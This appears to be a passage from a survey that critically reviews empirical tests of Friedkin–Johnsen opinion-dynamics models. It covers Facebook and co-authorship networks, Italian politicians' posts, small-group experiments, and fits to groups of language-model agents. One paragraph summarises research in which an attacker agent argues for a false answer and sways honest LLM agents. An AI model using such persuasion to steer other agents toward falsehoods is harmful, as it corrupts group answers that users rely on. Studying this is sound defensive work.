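The Facebook run differs from the synthetic run in these settings:

| Setting | Synthetic run | Facebook run |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,000 | 4,038 |
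| Learning-rate constant η | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sharing probability α | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Kernel width σ | 1 | 0.32 |
| Adversary's target | −1 in the first dimension only | (0, −1.5) |

Stubbornness, the maximum reasoning level and the penalties on posts are the same in both runs. On Facebook, the adversary weights opinions in each dimension by 3, while the defender weights them by 1.

The new settings make people much easier to move. If everyone in a cluster sees the adversary's post equally often, sharing doubles the evidence, compared with a factor of 1.43 before. Together with the higher η, this makes the learning rate 2.8 times as high for the same direct exposure. By the earlier estimate for the σ sweep, the adversary can then hold a cluster about 2.8σ from its initial opinion, compared with about one σ in the synthetic run. Because σ is now smaller, the distances are nearly the same, about 0.9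 and 1.

The high learning rate also brings the model close to instability. If everyone in a cluster is certain to see the adversary's post and never sees the defender's, and interest fades at a rate of κ = 1, the correct sum over all showings gives a learning rate of 3.2. Opinions start to swing more widely each round above about 2.4. The paper's formula, which omits the first showing, gives 1.2. The paper doesn't report the fading rates, so either learning rate could be close to the actual one.

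As in the synthetic run, Bayiz and colleagues show in text and plots that the adversary draws nearby clusters towards its target, while the defender keeps the rest of the population near its initial opinions.

This kind of split follows almost directly from the settings. At σ = 0.32, a post rarely reaches anyone more than one unit away, so an adversary with one post per round cannot influence people across the whole layout at once. The run includes no comparison that would show what the Facebook data contributed, such as the same game on 4,038 randomly scattered points or with messages travelling along the recorded friendships. The results of the σ sweep on this network likewise reflect the layout.

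### Budget games on real graphs

Dhamal and colleagues keep the real ties of the karate club and of NetHEPT, whose 31,376 links come from physics papers co-written between 1991 and 2003. These ties don't show how much attention people give each other, so the researchers assigned weights using the partly random scheme described earlier. In the results below, each person gives half their weight to their contacts.

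They chose random weights because they had proved that, under one popular way of assigning weights, it makes no difference whom a camp targets, so a simulation using those weights would have been uninformative.

The earlier tables gave the results with a cap on spending per person. These are the results without one, with 5 units per camp in the karate club and 100 in NetHEPT:

| Setting | Karate club | NetHEPT |
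|---|---|---|
| Sum of final opinions, equal budgets | 0.16 | 73.25 |
| Sum if camp A doubles its budget | 5.88 | 347.08 |
| Budget B needs to bring the sum to zero | 5.14 | 136.52 |
| Sum with diminishing returns, t = 2 | 0.46 | −0.84 |
| Sum with diminishing returns, t = 10 | 1.12 | −12.42 |

The first three rows can be calculated from two numbers per network, the value of one unit spent on each camp's best target. Working backwards gives values of 1.145 for A and 1.114 for B in the karate club, and 2.74 for A and 2.01 for B in NetHEPT. A's 100 units in NetHEPT raise the sum by 274, and B needs 274/2.01, or about 136.5 units, to cancel that increase.

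Camp A therefore wins on NetHEPT because the random draw gave it a better top target than B's. Most of its lead also depends on putting all 100 units on one physicist. With a cap of one unit per person, the lead shrinks from 73 to under 3, and with diminishing returns B comes out ahead. The value t = 10 is extreme, because if a camp spreads its 100 units evenly over the whole network, each person gets less than a hundredth of a unit, which still has 60% of the effect of a full unit.

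Fast convergence looks more robust than the identity of the winner. Opinions settle within 8 to 10 rounds in the karate club and 12 to 15 in NetHEPT, although NetHEPT has about 450 times as many people. Convergence is fast because everyone gives half their weight to things outside the conversation, so the distance to the final opinions at least halves every round. In the earlier example of one stubborn member in a crowd of 1,000 with no other anchor, the gap took about 700 rounds to halve.

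None of these opinions came from the members of the two networks. Hunter and Zaman's placement study and Jalan and Papachristou's misreporting study do estimate opinions from what users wrote or from a blog's political side, but in both, a computer still chose what the players did.

### Two politicians on Facebook

In their study of personalised feeds, Galante and colleagues use the recorded behaviour of two real rivals. In the summer of 2019 Giuseppe Conte was Italy's prime minister, supported by Movimento 5 Stelle and Matteo Salvini's party, Lega. In August Salvini withdrew Lega's support, hoping to force an election and gain votes. Movimento 5 Stelle found other partners instead, and Conte became prime minister again on 5 September.

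From 7 July to 22 September, the two men published 1,162 Facebook posts. Conte wrote 125 of them, or about 11%. The study measures popularity by each man's share of their combined followers. Conte's share was a little over a fifth and rose suddenly in August, by two or three percentage points at most.

In the model, each post comes from one of two politicians, whose opinions never change. A user who likes a post moves to a weighted average of their current opinion, their initial opinion and the politician's opinion. This is a Friedkin–Johnsen update in which users are influenced by politicians but not by friends. The probability that a user likes a post is exp(−8.25d²), where d is the distance between the user's opinion and the politician's, and each like adds to the politician's popularity. In this case, every user sees every post, with no personalisation.

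The first issue is general politics, on which Salvini stands at 0, Conte at 0.76 and the average user at 0.5. The second is whether the government should fall, on which Salvini stands at 1 and Conte at 0. Both men post about politics until 28 July, then about the government's fall until 1 September, then about politics again.

The table gives the expected number of likes from one user per 100 posts, about 89 by Salvini and 11 by Conte. It shows how Conte could gain while posting much less.

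| User's opinion | Likes for Salvini | Likes for Conte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on politics | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 on the fall of the government | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 on the fall of the government | 0.1 | 9.9 |

If users are neutral about the government's fall, Salvini wins because he posts more. If most users oppose it, nearly all of his posts get no likes, and Conte gains with an eighth as many posts.

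If the public is assumed to be strongly opposed to the government's fall, the simulated share follows the rise in Conte's real share during August. But Galante and colleagues had no poll of these users. They looked for a distribution of opinions that would produce the rise, so the match does not test the model. They say that many parameters are unknown and that the model gives qualitative insight rather than a precise fit, though they found similar behaviour for several parameter choices.

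The study's conclusion that fear of political instability mainly explains the trend goes further than the evidence. A prime minister in a crisis is in the news every day, and people may follow him to find out what happens next. The data show who gained followers, but not whether anybody changed their mind. The study also does not test whether rivals play equilibrium strategies, because the politicians in the simulation make no choices. Their posting rates come from the data, and the dates on which they change topic are fixed in advance.

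In a separate check in the same work, 110 Instagram influencers generally gained followers faster in months when they posted more. This fits the model's prediction that frequent posting is an advantage, although the influencers could also have posted more because they were attracting attention.

According to the study, such tests are rare because researchers have to turn opinions into numbers, decide what counts as a link between two people, and measure how an opinion changes after an interaction. Measuring that change is hardly possible online. All three tasks are easier in a laboratory.

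### Small groups in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on the Friedkin–Johnsen model used small groups. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) reports experiments with 30 groups of four people on 15 issues, all dilemmas about risk. For each issue, people stated how confident they would have to be, from 0 to 1, to choose a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. To measure influence, the experimenters asked each participant to divide chips between themselves and the others according to the weight each person had carried in their decision.

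The design provides almost all the model's inputs. The opinions are numbers, and the chips give the rows of W. If stubbornness equals the weight people give themselves, as in the four-person example near the start, the model predicts the final opinions with no parameters left to fit.

Suppose four people start at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and each keeps 40 of 100 chips and gives 20 to each of the others. With θ = 0.4, the model predicts final opinions of 0.45, 0.54, 0.59 and 0.72. DeGroot averaging with the same chips predicts that all four will agree on 0.575. A careful experiment would easily detect this difference, and a group that discusses the dilemma and still disagrees counts against DeGroot.

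Proskurnikov and Tempo write that, unlike many other models of opinion formation, the Friedkin–Johnsen model has been validated by experiments on small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a similar judgement by Friedkin and Bullo that it is the only such model tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. This is a good reason to use it as a baseline, but weaker evidence that it is right, since a model can be the best tested because its rivals have hardly been tested.

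The chips are also an imperfect measure of influence because people hand them out after the discussion. Someone who ended up close to a colleague's view may credit that colleague with influence for that reason. The weights would then partly reflect the final opinions they are supposed to predict. A campaign would also need to know the weights for a whole town before people talked.

Psychologists have studied opinion change in groups for longer, mostly without these models in mind. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) describes an experiment in which 129 people in 43 groups of three discussed the legalisation of marijuana and gave their opinions before and after. The researchers asked whether members with extreme opinions talk more, and whether a group with an extreme member becomes more polarised. If extreme members talk more, the weights in W would depend on the opinions, whereas the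 basic Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps them fixed.

The same paper, which uses an online game to study influence between pairs of people, attributes the shortage of tests partly to the difficulty of imitating real interactions while controlling the conditions. It argues that data collection and theory have developed separately as a result.

### Averaging or copying

Not all experiments have supported averaging. According to a summary by Dhamal and colleagues, Das, Gollapudi and Munagala reported experimental observations in 2014 that the widely studied models do not explain. They proposed a new model that combines DeGroot averaging with the copying of the voter model.

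How much it matters whether people average their friends' opinions or copy one of them depends on what a player wants. Suppose 100 people each hear one friend at 0.2 and another at 0.8. If they average, all 100 move to 0.5. If each copies one of the two friends at random, about 50 move to 0.2 and 50 to 0.8. The expected average opinion is 0.5 in both cases, and for any mixture of the two rules, as long as the weights stay fixed.

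The budget games, in which camps care only about the sum of opinions, would therefore give the same expected result under either rule. Games about polarisation would give different results because copying keeps opinions apart, and so would the message game, because people's opinions decide whom they hear next. To tell the two rules apart, an experimenter has to compare the model's predictions with individual opinions, not just group averages.

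### When people only say yes or no

Outside the laboratory, opinions are rarely recorded as numbers. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* covers the common case where an observer sees only whether each person's opinion is above a threshold such as 0.5, for example because the measurement is coarse or privacy rules hide the exact value. The task is to find which parameter values are compatible with a record of yes and no answers.

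A record of yes-or-no answers can be consistent with many levels of stubbornness. Suppose three people in a line have initial opinions (1, 0, 0) and the same stubbornness θ. For every θ above 0.5, the first person's opinion stays above the threshold in every round and the other two stay below it, so the answers are always yes, no, no.

A unit push on the middle person raises the sum of final opinions by 2.14 if θ is 0.6 and by 1.21 if θ is 0.9. The same push on somebody with no friends raises it by 1. A campaign that fitted the model to this record could not tell whether talking to the middle person was much more effective than talking to somebody with no friends.

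### Groups of language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 fit the model to groups of *language-model agents*, programs that exchange written answers. Unlike in a study of a town, an experimenter can set the exact network, ask for every agent's belief in every round and repeat the conversation as often as needed.

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fits both DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen dynamics to groups in which all agents run on the same model. The equations fit groups of DeepSeek V3 agents best and groups of Mistral Large agents worst. The fitted stubbornness θ ranges from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini.

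Both values of θ are below the 0.3 to 0.5 used in most of the examples above. In a group where everybody gives equal weight to everybody, themselves included, the final spread of opinions is θ times the initial spread. In such a group, GPT-4o mini agents would keep 18% of their disagreement, and Mistral agents only 2%. The Mistral figure is less reliable because the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits those agents badly. The paper suggests that they may combine opinions in some other way.

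*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tests how well the model fits finished conversations and how well it forecasts later rounds. In one example, an attacker at the centre of a star argues for a false answer, much like the stubborn agents discussed earlier, and the honest agents around it drift towards that answer as the equations predict. For the forecasts, the parameters come from rounds 0 to 7 alone, and the model then predicts rounds 8 to 10. These predictions are less accurate than the fits to whole conversations because errors accumulate.

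Predicting three late rounds is also an easy test. In the line of three people with θ = 1/2, opinions were within about 0.01 of their final values after four rounds. If the agents settle at a similar speed, a forecast that nobody moves after round 7 would also do well, so the model's success means little unless it beats that forecast.

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) starts from the observation that the Friedkin–Johnsen model describes these discussions. Each agent's belief is a set of probabilities for the possible answers to a question, and the group's answer is a weighted average of the agents' initial beliefs. The title suggests that the weights depend on the question, as in a *mixture of experts*. If so, weights fitted on one question may not hold for the next, and a player who learned who was influential in one discussion might target the wrong agent in another.

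An alternative approach uses equations from physics to predict each agent's next answer instead of a gradual change of opinion. *Physics of Agents* (2026) tests it on 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, over eight rounds and 60 questions. The best version reaches a balanced accuracy of about 80% on questions with a correct answer and 82% on matters of opinion, where guessing would give 50%. These forecasts are one step ahead, so they do not show how well the method would predict the final answers in a discussion.

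These results are good evidence about networks of language-model agents. For a town, they show at most that simple averaging equations can describe conversations in ordinary language, because a language model's stubbornness depends on its training and tells us little about how stubborn the residents are.

### What was real in each test

The table lists the sources of each study's links, opinions and player behaviour. The group experiments and the fits to discussions without an attacker have no players.

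| Study | Source of the links | Source of the opinions | Source of the players' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayiz and colleagues, Facebook run | Computed from positions in a drawing of the friendship network | Positions in the same drawing | Computed by an approximate equilibrium method |
| Dhamal and colleagues | Real ties with partly random weights | All set to 0 at the start | Computed best plans |
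| Hunter and Zaman | Twitter follower ties, weighted by posting rates | Estimated from tweets | Simulated agent with computed targets |
| Jalan and Papachristou | Real ties on Twitter, Reddit and political blogs | Sentiment analysis, or a blog's political side | Computed equilibrium |
| Galante and colleagues, Italian case | None between users; every post reaches everyone | Assumed, and partly chosen to match follower counts | Observed posting rates, assumed positions and topics |
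| Friedkin–Johnsen group experiments | Chips handed out by participants | Stated by participants | No players |
| *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* | Set by the experimenters | Stated by language-model agents | No players |
| *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* | Set by the experimenters | Stated by language-model agents | Attacker placed by the experimenters |
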